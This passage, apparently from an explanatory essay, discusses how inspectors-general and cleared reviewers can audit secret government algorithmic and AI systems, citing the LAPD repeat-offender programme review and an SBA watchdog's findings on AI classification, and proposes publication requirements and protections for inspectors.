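For material that must stay secret, cleared reviewers and inspectors-general are the best available substitute. An inspector-general, an internal watchdog with a duty to report problems, can read files that no academic will see. In March 2019 the inspector-general for the Los Angeles police reviewed a programme that scored people as likely repeat offenders, and found that officers had chosen and tracked them inconsistently. The department ended the programme the next month. A watchdog can also check how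 an agency classifies its AI systems. In 2026 one told the US Small Business Administration that it needed a better way to identify high-impact AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

These reviewers can confirm that a test took place, recalculate an error rate and check whether a claim of secrecy is honest. They can't easily replace a research community, because a single office chooses the questions, may have nobody who understands machine learning, and produces one analysis that no other team can repeat. The public may also get no figures, as happened with the Independent Monitoring Authority's review of the Advances model. Cleared reviewers would be more useful if they had to publish the number of people a system flagged, its error rates by group, a description of what they left out and a date for reconsidering those omissions.

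Inspectors also need protection from the governments they inspect, because one who expects to be fired for a critical report may choose a safer subject. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors-general in January 2025, including the one at the Small Business Administration, though that office still published its criticism of the agency's AI classifications the following year.
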